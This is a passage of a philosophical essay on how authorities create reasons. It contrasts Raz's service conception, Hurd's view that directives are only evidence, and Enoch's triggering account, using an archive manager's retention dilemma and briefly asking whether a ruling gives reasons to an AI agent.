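# How Authorities Create Reasons: Enoch's Triggering Account, Darwall's Second-Personal Account, and Artificial Agents

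## What it means for an authority to create a reason

Practical authority is the power to change what other people ought to do by telling them to do it. Parents, employers, legislatures and courts all claim to have it. Philosophers of law disagree about whether anyone has it, because it is not obvious how one person's order could change another person's reasons. The contemporary philosophers David Enoch and Stephen Darwall offer competing explanations of how it could. Sceptics hold that an order is at most a sign of reasons people already had.

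An archive holds records that name private individuals. Its manager has read the statute on how long the archive must keep them and is confident that it requires five years. Deleting the records at that point would also better protect the people named in them from leaks. A court then rules that the statute requires seven years, but the manager finds nothing persuasive in the court's opinion. Does the ruling change what she should do after five years, or only what she should believe about the statute?

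The two answers have different implications when the court is wrong. If the court read the statute correctly, the manager already had to keep the records for seven years, and the ruling may have only informed her of it. Suppose instead that the statute requires only five. If the ruling bears only on belief, it was misleading evidence, and a manager who sees this has no reason left to keep the records past five years. If the ruling bears on action, she should keep them for seven years anyway, because the court has so ruled. She cannot tell from how confident she feels whether she has read the statute correctly.

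### Reasons and duties

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* treats it as a relation between a fact, an action and a particular agent. The fact that a leak would hurt the people named in the records favours deletion, even if the manager has never considered it. The fact that somebody may need the records for a lawsuit in the sixth year favours keeping them. Both are background reasons, which means they exist before any court gets involved. They also have weights, and ordinarily a person ought to do whatever the weightier reasons support.

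A court can add to the manager's reasons by threatening to fine her, but a blackmailer could also give her reasons by making threats. The right to rule involves something more, which Kirby (2017) makes explicit in *The Service Conception*: the command itself creates a reason, and any threatened punishment only adds further ones. Himma (2024), however, argues in *The Nature of Authority* that only directives backed by a threat of sanctions count as authoritative. That may be right about the concept of authority, but the manager can still ask whether she has any reason to comply apart from the fine.

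The court also claims to impose a duty, which is different from a strong reason. The encyclopedia entry *Legal Obligation and Authority* illustrates the difference with two cases. A high court has important reasons not to reverse itself too often, but no legal obligation to refrain. Someone who crosses a stranger's lawn without consent breaches an obligation, though the reason against doing it may be trivial. Duties can also be overridden. In Heuer's example in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way when an elderly relative urgently needs help, even if helping the relative is not itself a duty. So weight can't be what makes the manager's duty to keep the records a duty. It might be a light one, and it might be overridden. If thieves were about to seize the files, she could be right to destroy them.

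### What a directive claims to do

Suppose that before the court ruled, the manager had consulted a professor of records law, who told her that the statute sets a period of seven years. The professor is a theoretical authority, someone whose statements give others reason to believe something. If the professor has misread the statute, the manager's duties do not change. A practical authority's directives (its orders, rulings or rules) give others new reasons or duties to act. A court can be both kinds of authority, since judges are experienced in reading statutes and their rulings are good evidence of what statutes require. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* takes as a starting point the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's line that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". The court takes the decision from the manager in this way, whereas the professor leaves it with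 her.

The reason that a practical authority claims to give is content-independent, meaning that it comes from the directive's having been issued, not from the merits of what the directive requires. If the court had said six or eight years instead, the manager would have had a reason to keep the records for that long, even with no change in the interests of anyone named in them. There are presumably limits, and an order to post the files online might exceed them. Klosko (2011), in *Are Political Obligations Content Independent?*, describes the same idea for law in general, where citizens are to obey the law because it is the law. He adds that most current scholars accept the idea, though it remains open to theoretical and practical criticism. It is safest to read content-independence as a description of the reasons courts claim to give, since it is disputed whether they succeed in giving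 them.

Content-independence leaves open how the new reason affects the subject's other reasons. Raz thinks that a directive gives the subject both a reason to do as directed and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Adams illustrates this with a judge who has to apply a minimum sentence to a defendant whose circumstances call for leniency. The judge need not think the case for leniency is weak, but the rule excludes it from the decision, and the judge passes the harsh sentence with regret. Similarly, the manager may not weigh the court's ruling against the privacy of the people named in the records and find that privacy wins. Nor may the manager delete the records on the ground that the court misread the statute. A reason that replaces some of the subject's other reasons, rather than being weighed alongside them, is a pre-emptive reason. Raz also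 calls a reason to act as directed combined with an exclusionary reason a "protected" reason, and as Kirby explains, he takes a duty to consist in this combination.

Heuer points out that excluded reasons keep their force. If a parent has promised to choose a school by the child's interests alone and then pays for a distant and expensive one, the distance and expense are still real burdens. Likewise, two more years of exposure is still a real loss to the people in the files, despite the ruling. The exclusion also applies in only one direction. A manager who keeps the records because she hates throwing things away has done nothing wrong, but she may not delete them for an excluded reason. Raz even allows that if she had miscounted the years and deleted the records early, without acting on any excluded reason, her mistake could in principle have served her reasons as a whole better than obedience.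 It might not have, because the ruling also gave her a new reason to keep the records.

Critics including Heidi Hurd have attacked exclusionary reasons since Raz proposed them. Adams defends the idea but rejects Raz's version, in which exclusion governs what may motivate a person. Adams's most serious objection is that people cannot choose which reason they act for, so they cannot comply with a reason to act for one reason and not another. Adams instead holds that an exclusionary reason determines which facts count towards a given kind of choice. This differs from the more familiar idea of undercutting, in which a consideration stops being a reason because the facts have changed. If someone had already removed the names from the records, for example, privacy would no longer favour deletion. The ruling leaves the names in place but changes the manager's choice from setting a good retention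 policy to carrying out a legal requirement, where her views on good policy don't count. Adams's version seems easier to defend in the archive's case, because an auditor who asks why the records are gone wants to know what justified deleting them, not what privately motivated the manager.

### Raz's service conception

Raz needs to explain why anyone should accept such a restriction. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks how subjecting one's will to another's can be justified. He answers with the service conception, which holds that authority is legitimate when it serves its subjects by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby and Himma both describe this as the most influential theory in the field. The theory has three main steps.

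It begins with the dependence thesis, which holds that an authority's directive should reflect reasons that already apply to its subjects. These include moral reasons and other people's interests, so the court does not have to please the archive. The court should consider what the legislature enacted, the people named in the records and the people who may need those records later, but not the judge's shares in a storage company. In Kirby's formulation, the directive must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh those reasons. A directive that rests on an honest misjudgement can still bind, because otherwise the manager would have to redo the court's work before she knew whether to obey.

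According to the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate, in the normal case, if the subject would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by intending to follow its directives than by not intending to. Conforming to a reason here means doing what it favours, so the manager can conform even if she has no idea why seven years is the right period. Consent plays only a small part in the theory, so it matters little that she never agreed to the court's jurisdiction.

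Some invented figures show why the manager's confidence about this ruling doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that a hundred questions about retention periods come up, and that the court answers 95 correctly while the manager on her own would answer 80 correctly. If she always follows the court, she gets 95 right. Suppose instead that she departs from the court in the ten cases where she is confident it has erred, and is right in three of them. She gains three correct answers, loses seven, and finishes with 91. If all mistakes are equally serious, departing from the court improves her results only when she is right in more than half of the cases in which she departs. A manager who departed five times and was right four times would finish with 98, and if she could pick out that class of cases in advance, the court would fail Raz's test for those cases. On this theory, then, the manager's duty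 depends on how her judgement compares with the court's over a run of cases, so not everyone must obey every court. Her certainty about this one case is weak evidence of how the two compare.

Raz adds an independence condition, which excludes authority over matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Whom to marry is plausibly such a matter, but how long an archive keeps its records is not.

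The last step is pre-emption, in which the directive replaces the subject's own weighing of reasons. This follows from the other two steps. The court was supposed to consider the privacy of the people named when it ruled. If the manager now weighs their privacy against the ruling, she counts it twice and gives up the gain in accuracy that justified following the court. For Raz, then, the ruling changes what she should do, provided that the court passes the test, even if it misread the statute.

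Raz's 2006 article also holds that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because people cannot reliably benefit from an authority they cannot reliably identify. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses this condition to criticise the theory, and Kirby argues that Raz's theory faces a problem whether or not it includes the condition. If subjects must reliably believe that an authority is legitimate, then obedience remains an exercise of their own judgement, as Raz wants, but people with false beliefs about what is good will not be subject to the authority of a government that acts on true ones, which Raz does not want. The manager's case is easier, because she needs good grounds for thinking that courts read statutes better than she does, and she can have those without checking this ruling.

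### Why Enoch and Darwall start from Raz

The service conception specifies when a directive binds, but it explains much less about how issuing one creates a duty. Suppose the court ruled on a Tuesday. On Monday, the court was already better than the manager at reading statutes, and she already had her reasons about privacy and lawsuits. The whole case for obeying the court was in place, but she had no duty that came from a ruling. If Raz is right, she had one by Tuesday evening, and the only thing that had changed was that the judges had issued a document.

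Enoch looks outside the law to explain that gap. In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), he starts with someone who asks another person to read a draft. The request gives the other person a particular reason to read it, which they did not have before. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving. He applied the idea to authority in *Authority and reason-giving* (2014). In a Hebrew article, *סמכות ומתן טעמים* (2018), he proposes that an important step towards understanding authority is to recognise it as a special case of robust reason-giving and to build a general theory of robust reason-giving.

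Darwall agrees with Raz that the creation of exclusionary reasons "is a mark of practical authority" (quoted in Adams), but he rejects Raz's justification for that authority. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that better conformity with reasons is a reason "of the wrong kind" for thinking that anyone has authority over anyone else.

This leaves three questions. How could a court's ruling create a reason that the manager did not have the day before? If Enoch or Darwall can explain this, does the explanation answer a sceptic who holds that the ruling was only evidence of a reason she already had? And could a ruling also create a reason for an artificial agent, an AI system that pursues tasks by taking actions and not only by producing text?

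Suppose the archive lets such an AI system run its deletion schedule, and someone adds the court's ruling to the system's instructions. The system now keeps the records for seven years. Resetting a timer would have the same effect, and nobody thinks the court would thereby give the timer a reason. Himma holds that authoritative directives govern only personal and rationally competent beings, which would exclude the timer and perhaps the AI system. But he bases his claims about authority on how people use the word, and he grants that such claims can become true or false as usage changes. Whether the court has given the AI system a reason depends on what receiving a reason requires of the recipient, and Enoch and Darwall give different answers to that question.

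## The sceptical view that directives are only evidence

Evidentialist scepticism is the view that directives are at most evidence of what people already had reason to do. Heidi Hurd defends it for law as a whole in *Challenging Authority* (1991). A sceptic of this kind can agree with Raz that courts read statutes better than archive managers do, and still deny that the ruling gave the manager a new reason to keep the records. The sceptic thinks the court's skill shows only that the manager should take its opinion seriously when she works out what the statute requires.

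Hurd begins with a driver who stops at a red light at two in the morning. The night is clear and the boulevard is deserted, but the driver waits, and would feel some guilt about crossing. If a red light were only advice that crossing was dangerous, this driver could see that the advice was bad and drive on. Hurd thinks drivers wait because they take the light as a command. She then asks whether a command could give them the kind of reason they think they have.

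### Advice, requests and commands

Hurd distinguishes theoretical, influential and practical authority by how a speaker's words affect the hearer's reasons. On her definition, a speaker has theoretical authority over a hearer if and only if the speaker's statement that the hearer ought to do something gives the hearer a reason to believe that there are reasons to do it. For example, a reliable forecaster who advises you to take an umbrella gives you grounds to think it will rain, but your reasons to take the umbrella are the rain and your wish to stay dry.

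Influential authority is the power to give someone a new reason by trying to get them to act, as people do when they make requests. Your friend may already know that you need help and have several reasons to give it. Asking her gives her another, and "because I asked you to" is a sensible answer if she asks why she should help. This reason is content-independent, but she may weigh it against her other reasons and refuse.

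Hurd defines practical authority as the power to give a new and sufficient reason by issuing a command. A mother who tells her son to take his umbrella "because I told you to" claims to have settled the matter, so she does not expect him to weigh her words against how silly he feels carrying it. Hurd identifies this kind of reason with Raz's protected reason.

Hurd defines practical authority more narrowly than is usual. Someone who thought that court rulings give weighty reasons, without excluding any others, would credit courts with practical authority in the usual sense but only with influential authority in Hurd's. She therefore needs one argument that practical authority in her narrow sense is incoherent, and another that influential authority is coherent but nothing gives it to the law.

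### The charge of incoherence

Hurd assumes that a rational person acts on the balance of the reasons available to her. But a command is supposed to make people act as directed even when they think the balance favours something else, which raises the question of how obeying it could be rational. Raz answers that people sometimes have reason not to act on their own view of the balance, and he and the philosopher Leslie Green offer an example. A businessman comes home exhausted and has to decide that evening whether to accept a risky proposal. He thinks it looks good, but he turns it down because he doesn't trust his judgment when he is this tired. On Raz's analysis, his tiredness is a reason not to act on the reasons for accepting.

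Hurd replies that the businessman's tiredness is evidence that he has made a mistake and that the proposal has drawbacks he would notice in the morning. It isn't itself a reason for action. If he is right to refuse, it is because of those likely drawbacks, which are part of the ordinary balance of reasons. He has acted on his best estimate of that balance, allowing for his own unreliability.

Promises look like a better example for Raz, because a promise seems to bind even someone who judges well. Hurd imagines a brother who promises to look after his mother so that his sister can take a vacation. After a few days he gets tired of it and hires a home companion. Many people would say that he wasn't entitled to weigh his boredom against the promise. Hurd accepts that people feel this way, but points out that the example only shows that people expect promisors to disregard the balance of reasons.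 It was supposed to show that doing so can be rational. Anyone who doubts that laws can exclude reasons should have the same doubt about promises.

Hurd's general argument can be applied to the archive. After the ruling, the manager may not act on her reasons for deleting the records. Thinking about those reasons would then have little point, and might move her to delete. With no reasons for deletion to weigh, she doesn't need to consider the reasons for keeping the records either. She is left only with the fact that the court told her to keep them. Hurd asks whether that fact alone could make it rational to do so. If it could, a command could make anything rational, including a kamikaze mission. But if the rationality of keeping the records depends on something else, such as the needs of future litigants, then a manager who acts only because the court said so is ignoring what would make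 her action rational.

Raz would answer that only a legitimate authority's commands bind, and that courts are legitimate if people conform to their reasons better by following the courts' commands. Hurd thinks this reintroduces the problem. To know that the court meets this test, the manager would have to work out the balance of reasons in every case and compare her answers with the court's, which is what the court's authority forbids. She couldn't check the court for a trial period and trust it afterwards, because its record might get worse. Watching for obvious errors wouldn't be enough either, because the court might be like a calculator that fails only on long sums, where nobody notices.

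This part of the argument is weak. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore (2023), a legal philosopher who debated exclusionary reasons with Raz three times in the 1980s, distinguishes three things an exclusionary reason could be: a reason not to be motivated by certain considerations, a reason not to think about them, or something that strips them of their bearing on what is right. Raz always meant the first. He thought people were obviously free to think about excluded reasons, since they could go through the arguments for amusement. The manager may therefore check the court's work as often as she likes, provided that she doesn't act on her disagreement. Hurd acknowledges Raz's position but replies that a person who can't act on her deliberations will find them pointless or risky. But checking the court's record isn't pointless if the manager can learn from it whether to follow the court at all.

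The other reason comes from Hurd's own account of how to recognise a theoretical authority. She says people can do this without judging the merits of the advice, by checking whether the adviser has the right motives, good facilities for finding facts and enough time to deliberate. The manager could presumably use the same signs to tell whether a court passes Raz's test.

Hurd's treatment of the tired businessman is harder to answer. Raz's case for following the court rests on the judges' training and on their record compared with the manager's. These are excellent reasons to believe the court, just as the businessman's exhaustion is a reason to doubt himself. But Raz needs a further argument to show that they are also reasons to obey the court when it is wrong. Hurd adds that a person who obeys a mistaken law acts against the balance of reasons when she could have avoided doing so. Raz can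 reply that people who try to pick out the mistakes usually do worse. This reply covers a manager who only feels sure that the court is wrong, but not one who knows it.

Moore draws a different conclusion from the problems with exclusionary reasons. In a 1989 article that Hurd quotes, he proposed that legal norms give ordinary reasons to conform, which may carry great weight but which stronger reasons can override. He also argued there that people can't choose which of their reasons they act on, which is the objection to Raz that Adams takes most seriously. If Moore is right, the law could still create reasons without creating the exclusionary ones that Hurd attacks.

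### Whether law can add an ordinary reason

Hurd accepts that this proposal is coherent. The son in her example might persuade his mother that she can't exclude his reasons for leaving the umbrella at home. She could reply that her words at least count as a request, and that he owes his parents so much that he should give their requests great weight. He would then nearly always do as she said, "as if" she had practical authority. The same might be true of citizens and the state.

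A defender of this view of law has to explain why enacting a law adds a reason to comply with it. Hurd sets two conditions on the explanation. It can't appeal to the merits of what the law requires, because the law would then only be evidence of those merits. It also can't rely on forbidding people to consider opposing reasons, because the alleged incoherence would then return. She tests the idea on the case she considers most favourable to it, a direct democracy in which every citizen votes on every law. Suppose that this democracy and a dictatorship enact the same bad laws. Do the democracy's citizens have a reason to comply that the dictator's subjects lack?

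One proposal, from H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, is reciprocity. Others defer to your vote when you are in the majority, so you owe them the same when you lose. Hurd objects that many citizens never take part and so never accept this benefit. She also doubts that such deference is a benefit. People want their side to win because they think it is right, and if it is wrong, winning does not make them better off.

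An appeal to gratitude would cover the citizens who receive benefits without accepting them. But people don't usually owe gratitude for benefits that others produce while going about their own business, and most people who respect democratic laws aren't making a special effort for those who stay at home. Even where people do owe gratitude, it is unclear why they must show it by giving weight to every law.

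Hardly anyone has given consent. Living in a country or applying for a passport may suggest that a person would consent, but these acts don't express an intention to do so. Hurd also argues that consent wouldn't be enough even if everyone had given it. She thinks that consent works like a promise, and that someone who makes a promise only tells others what they intend to do. If others rely on the promise and would be harmed by a change of plan, the person who made it has a new reason to keep it. But that reason is to avoid harming them, and it varies with how much harm they would suffer. Moore cites a later article by Hurd (2017) for the view that promises and oaths only give people reason to believe that their earlier decisions were sounder than the ones they would make under temptation.

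Rawls later proposed a natural duty to support just institutions, which binds people whatever they have done. Hurd asks what makes democratic institutions just. If they are just because they tend to produce just laws, then the fact that a law passed is evidence that it is just, and a citizen who knows that a particular law is unjust has no reason left to follow it. If they are just because their procedures are fair, in that everyone has a say, she asks why anyone should value having a say. She answers that a fully rational person would value it only for the better results it brings. Fair procedures therefore matter only for their results, and the law is again only evidence of what is just.

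Her second argument is most open to doubt at that last step, which she asserts more than she argues for. Suppose two courts issue the same ruling against the archive, but only one let the archive present its side. The manager seems to have a complaint against the other court even if a hearing would have changed nothing. Hurd could say that people resent such treatment because closed proceedings usually lead to more mistakes. But the manager still seems to have a complaint when everyone knows that no mistake occurred, which suggests that people also care about how others treat them when making decisions that bind them. A further argument is needed to show that this creates a reason to comply, but Hurd hasn't shown that no such argument could succeed. She also proceeds by elimination, so she doesn't rule out any source of reasons missing from her list.

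### How much a ruling is worth as evidence

If Hurd is right, the manager should treat the ruling as she would treat the professor's advice. How much difference it makes then depends on how reliable the court is and how sure she was beforehand. Suppose that the only possibilities are five years and seven, and that she gives seven a probability of 10%. Suppose also that the court is right 70% of the time in cases that look to her as this one does, whichever answer is true. In 1,000 such cases, the statute would require seven years in 100, and the court would correctly say so in 70 of them. It would require five in the other 900, and the court would wrongly say seven in 270 of those. The court would therefore rule for seven years 340 times and be right in 70, so her new probability is

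0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 21%.

The ruling has doubled her estimate, but she should still believe that the statute requires five years. A ruling from a court that was right 95% of the time would have raised her estimate to about 68% and changed her mind.

Evidence can affect what she should do even when it doesn't change her mind. If deleting the records wrongly would be five times as bad as keeping them wrongly, she should keep them whenever the probability of seven years is above one in six, or about 17%. Her estimate was below that level before the ruling and is above it now. A sceptic can therefore explain why a conscientious manager would often comply with rulings she disagrees with. In the sceptic's view, the ruling has given her a better idea of the risk of deleting the records, but no new reason for action.

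Now suppose she has read everything the court read, and can see that it arrived at seven years only because it relied on a repealed amendment. The court would have made this mistake whether the right answer was five or seven, so its ruling is equally likely either way and her probability stays at 10%. According to the sceptic, the ruling gives her no reason to keep the records, and she may delete them after five years unless the fine or another consequence of deleting them counts against it.

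Sceptics disagree about whether someone who receives a directive should add it to her other evidence. The legal philosopher Donald Regan, as Hurd describes his view, compares directives to rules of thumb, which he calls indicator rules. Such a rule sums up the reasons that bear on a question. When a lawyer tells a client that two people should witness her will, the client can rely on the advice instead of consulting law books, but if she adds the advice to what the books say, she counts the same evidence twice. Regan's account therefore has something like Raz's pre-emption, but directives create no new reasons for action. Hurd objects that people often combine connected pieces of evidence. A thermometer and the ice on a lake both depend on the cold, and someone who looks at both isn't counting the same evidence twice.

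Her comparison doesn't quite fit the lawyer. The thermometer and the ice respond to the cold separately, so we can use each to correct the other, whereas the lawyer got her opinion from the books. If a client understands the books as well as the lawyer does, hearing the lawyer's conclusion adds little. Most clients don't understand them that well, so the advice gives them additional evidence. The manager who knows exactly where the court went wrong is an extreme case of the informed client, and Regan's warning about double-counting is right in that case.

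The calculation rests on the assumption that the manager should do what the statute requires, and Hurd would not accept this. She thinks that statutes, too, are at most evidence of what people morally ought to do. A sceptic who treated the ruling as only evidence of what the statute requires, but treated the statute as binding, would give the legislature the power she denies to the court. Hurd's view therefore also requires an estimate of how well the legislature judges how long archives should keep such records. She admits that showing that majorities are reliable about such questions would take a good deal of work, and she doesn't claim to have done it.

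Her view also doesn't imply that the court should let the manager off. Larry Alexander, who agrees that the law has only theoretical authority, points out that people who act on their own judgement will sometimes make mistakes that do more harm than the law's. He concludes that officials can have good reason to demand obedience and to punish even justified disobedience. The court might therefore be right to fine the manager even if she was right to delete the records.

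### Requests as evidence

Hurd does not extend her scepticism to requests. She credits Raz with convincing her, in conversation, that a beggar's request gives passers-by a new reason to give, since people who can see his need often wait until he asks. If his request only informed them of the need, it would be hard to explain why they wait. This concession matters because Enoch starts his explanation of authority from requests, and if a request can create a reason, a court's ruling might be able to as well.

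Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, rejects the concession. On his epistemic account, a request gives reasons only by revealing information. If you ask me for the salt, I learn that you want it, and I already had reason to give you what you want when doing so takes almost no effort. I would have had the same reason if I had learned of your wish in some other way. Weltman distinguishes objective reasons, which apply to people whether or not they know of them, from subjective reasons, which depend on what people know or believe. Someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has an objective reason not to drink it, but may have a subjective reason to drink it. Weltman argues that a request changes only the recipient's subjective reasons. He admits that almost nobody likes this account. Its main attraction is simplicity, since everyone agrees that requests convey information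 and Weltman needs nothing else to explain how they give reasons.

The obvious objection is that some requests tell the recipient nothing new. Suppose you share a cat with someone, and you both know that the litter box is dirty and that it is your turn to clean it. When she asks you to do it, you seem to gain a reason without learning anything. Weltman replies that you have almost certainly learned something, for instance that she is annoyed, or at least that she minds enough to bring it up. He accepts that if you could read her mind and already knew all this, her request would give you no further reason and might only draw your attention to the reasons you had.

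Weltman (2024), in *The Paper Chase Case and Epistemic Accounts of Request Normativity*, considers a sharper version. An academic knows that a colleague wants comments on a draft and will ask him for them at the next opportunity, so he leaves by the back door whenever he sees her approaching. If her request would tell him nothing new, the natural explanation is that he is avoiding the reason she would create by asking. Weltman instead explains his behaviour as wanting to be able to pretend that he didn't know. To support this, Weltman adds a third person in the office who says out loud what the colleague is coming for. The academic can no longer pretend, and Weltman thinks he now has no point in leaving, although she still hasn't asked.

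He also describes two neighbours who look after each other's cats. One learns that the other is about to ask for help during a conference, and quickly arranges a trivial trip for the same dates. Weltman judges this to be as bad as refusing the request, and infers that the neighbour had a reason to help before being asked. That seems right in this case, but being asked could still have given the neighbour another reason. Weltman replies that such an extra reason would make no interesting difference to what the person ought to do. This is plausible between neighbours who already owe each other favours, but less so when the person asked had little reason to help beforehand.

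Sometimes knowing what someone wants isn't enough to make it permissible to act on it. A friend may want you to stop him from ordering french fries, but it would be paternalistic to do so before he asks. Weltman explains this by separating the request from the consent that comes with it. The friend's consent makes it permissible to interfere, and he could have consented without making a request. This saves the epistemic account of requests, but only because Weltman allows that people can change what others may do by consenting. He also accepts that an insincere promise creates an obligation. Hurd would resist both claims, since she thinks promises and consent only inform others of what a person intends. A sceptic who wants to use Weltman's account against Enoch therefore has to either explain why consent can change what others may do when a court's ruling cannot, or defend Hurd's less plausible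 view that consent can't change it either.

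## Enoch's account: directives trigger reasons already there

Weltman thinks that requests give people reasons only by telling them things. Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011), accepts that people often give each other reasons this way, but he thinks there are two other ways. His account of authority depends on the differences between the three.

### Pointing out, triggering and asking

In one of Enoch's examples, a man has more or less decided to tell a colleague what he thinks of him. He challenges a friend to give him one reason not to, and she points out that a scene would spoil the intellectual atmosphere in their department. She has given him a reason, in an ordinary sense of the phrase. But the harm to the department already counted against making a scene, and he may have been too furious to notice. Enoch calls this purely epistemic reason-giving, because the friend changed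 only what the man was aware of. Hurd holds that courts and legislatures give reasons only in this way.

A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it. Enoch calls this triggering. The customers already had a general reason to save money, and perhaps also a conditional reason to buy less milk if the price went up. By raising the price, the grocer made that condition true. Similarly, a pedestrian who steps into the road gives an approaching driver a reason to stop, because the driver already had a reason to stop if someone started to cross. Enoch allows that people can trigger reasons in other ways, for instance by removing something that had defeated a reason, but he treats conditional reasons as the central case.

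The grocer may have been thinking only about her costs, but in his Hebrew article on authority, Enoch imagines a pedestrian who puts his foot on the crossing precisely to give the driver a reason to stop. The pedestrian still only triggers a reason, which seems different from what a police officer does when she orders the driver to stop.

The police officer's order resembles Enoch's main example of robust reason-giving, his request that you read his draft. He stipulates that the paper is mediocre and that its topic doesn't much interest you, so you have no reason to read it until he asks. Asking you seems different both from telling you that he would enjoy having you read it and from getting the university to deny tenure to uncollegial people, which would trigger your reason to protect your job.

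In *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, Lewis (2018) describes a candidate who is too proud to ask her friend to manage her campaign, although the friend already knows the candidate wants her to. Lewis thinks that when the candidate finally asks, the friend gains a new reason to help, though not an obligation. Weltman could reply, as he does about the litter box, that the friend has learned that the candidate wants her help badly enough to ask despite her pride.

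Cases like this probably can't settle the dispute, because the recipient of a request nearly always learns something from its timing or tone. Enoch himself suspects that many requests give reasons in all three ways at once, by revealing what the speaker wants, hinting at a favour in return, and robustly giving a further reason. He and Weltman disagree about whether that further reason exists.

### Why asking has to trigger something

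How could asking produce a reason where there was none? Before Enoch asks, you have no reason to read his draft, and afterwards you do. So it was already true, before he said anything, that you would have a reason if he asked. It is tempting to conclude that you already had a conditional reason to read the draft if asked, and that he triggered it in the way the grocer triggered your reason to save money. Enoch ends up accepting this conclusion, but he thinks the argument moves too fast, because there are two ways to read the conditional:

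- **Wide scope:** You have a reason to (read the draft if Enoch asks you to).
- **Narrow scope:** If Enoch asks you to read the draft, then you have a reason to read it.

On the wide-scope reading, you have a reason now, whether or not he ever asks. Until he asks, you can conform to it by keeping out of his way, like the academic in Weltman's example who leaves by the back door. Once he has asked, you can conform only by reading the draft, so the reason you had all along now favours reading it. On the narrow-scope reading, you may have no relevant reason until he asks. You had no reason to read the draft before the request and had one afterwards, but this shows only that the narrow-scope sentence is true, not that you had a conditional reason beforehand.

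But something has to explain why the narrow-scope sentence is true. If Enoch had merely said his draft was really cool, you would have gained no reason to read it. You might also have gained none if a stranger had asked you to read hers. The natural explanation is that you already had a wide-scope reason to read Enoch's draft if he asked, but no such reason to read it if he praised it or to read a stranger's draft if she asked.

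Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, calls this pattern the standard model. On this model, a person ought to do one thing because of something else they ought to do anyway. For example, you ought to post a parcel today because you promised to, and you ought to keep your promises. Schroeder argues that some normative explanations must work differently. His main example is the theory that all obligations come from God's commands. Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that this theory can't explain why anyone ought to obey God, because it leaves no prior obligation to obey God's commands.

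Schroeder replies that the same argument would defeat any fully general theory of obligation, including the theory that people ought to do whatever maximises utility. He therefore proposes a constitutive model, on which being under an obligation just is being commanded by God, roughly as being a bachelor is being an unmarried man. Someone who accepts this model can explain why God's commands bind people without appealing to a prior duty to obey them.

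Enoch finds the constitutive model of requests incredible. On that model, he could give you a reason to read his draft without triggering one, because his asking you to read it would be at least part of what your having that reason consists in. The parallel claim about God's commands is somewhat plausible because God has a unique place in the universe that Enoch lacks. The model also makes it hard to explain why requests give reasons only in some contexts.

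That leaves the standard model, unless there is a third model. Schroeder conjectures that there isn't, but neither he nor Enoch offers an argument for this. Enoch reports only that they couldn't think of another. He therefore argues by elimination, as Hurd does, and his argument is open to the same worry that the list is incomplete. He also concludes only that if people can give each other reasons robustly at all, they do it by triggering background reasons.

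The legal philosopher John Gardner suggested to Enoch that this could be put in terms of the premises of practical reasoning. A major premise states a general reason, and a minor premise states a fact that brings a case under it. Someone who points out a reason draws attention to premises that were already true, whereas someone who triggers a reason makes a new minor premise true. Only on the constitutive model could anyone add a major premise. In the archive's case, the major premise might be that the manager has reason to keep records for as long as the court rules that she must. The judges cannot make this premise true by ruling, but by ruling for seven years they make the minor premise true.

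### What sets a request apart

If requests trigger background reasons, it may seem that Enoch has lost the difference between asking a friend for comments and raising the price of milk. He thinks the difference lies in what the speaker intends. On his analysis, one person, A, attempts to give another person, B, a reason to do something robustly if and only if, and because, three conditions hold:

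1. A intends to give B a reason to do it, and communicates this intention to B.
2. A intends that B recognise this intention.
3. A intends that the reason B receives should depend, in an appropriate way, on B's recognising the intention that A has communicated.

The first condition excludes the grocer who was thinking only about her costs. To show that intending to give a reason isn't enough, Enoch borrows an example from David Estlund, who credits it to John Deigh. A brutal dictator's young son "orders" you to do something. He has no authority to give orders, even under his father's rules, but if you refuse, his father will fly into a rage and hurt innocent people. So you have a reason, and probably an obligation, to do what the boy says. He meant to give you a reason and succeeded, but only by triggering the reason you always had to protect innocent people.

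Threats show what is missing. Suppose a robber says he will kill you unless you hand over your wallet. A passer-by who warned you of this would give you exactly the same reason to hand it over. The robber's intention to give you a reason is part of what makes his words a threat, but it contributes nothing to the reason itself. He also doesn't care whether you take his words as a threat or as useful information about what he will do, because the threat works as long as you hand over the wallet.

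Requests are different. Suppose you don't care about Enoch or his requests, but the head of your department overhears him asking you to read his draft. You know she thinks you should, so you read it to keep her happy. Enoch gets his comments, but his request hasn't worked as he intended, since he wanted you to read the draft because he asked. The third condition requires this intention. He needn't want his request to be your only reason, and may also hope that you will find the paper interesting. Edmundson, in *Because I Said So*, thinks the condition is still too strong, since people who ask for things often don't care why others comply.

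As Enoch says, the second condition may be redundant, because a speaker who satisfies the third will normally satisfy the second too. He keeps it partly for clarity and partly to preserve the parallel with the philosopher Paul Grice, who analysed what speakers mean in terms of intentions they want their hearers to recognise.

Enoch admits that he can't fully explain the phrase "in an appropriate way". Suppose someone orders you to take a headache pill, and realising that they are trying to order you about gives you a headache. You now have a reason to take the pill, and it depends on your having recognised their intention, but not in the way they meant. Enoch has no general rule for excluding such cases, though he notes that other accounts that rely on causes and intentions have the same problem.

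All of this concerns what it takes to attempt to give a reason robustly. Enoch adds two conditions for success:

- **The non-normative condition:** B must recognise A's intentions and allow them to play an appropriate role in deciding what to do.
- **The normative condition:** the attempt must actually bring about a reason for B to do the thing, in the appropriate way. This requires an independent background reason for the attempt to trigger, which is roughly a reason for B to do what A intends B to have a reason to do.

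If you read the draft only to please the head of department, Enoch's request fails the non-normative condition. That condition concerns only whether the request has the kind of effect he intended, so he can still have given you a reason to read it.

The dictator's son fails the normative condition. He might have all three intentions, and you might be confused enough to obey him because you think he has authority over you, but he still hasn't robustly given you a reason, because you had no background reason to do as he says. You arguably did have such a reason, at least while his father was in power, but it depended on what his father would do, and the father might be just as angry if you had never understood that the boy was giving an order. Enoch has to rely on the phrase "in the appropriate way" to exclude that reason, so the gap he admits in his account matters here too.

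### From reasons to duties

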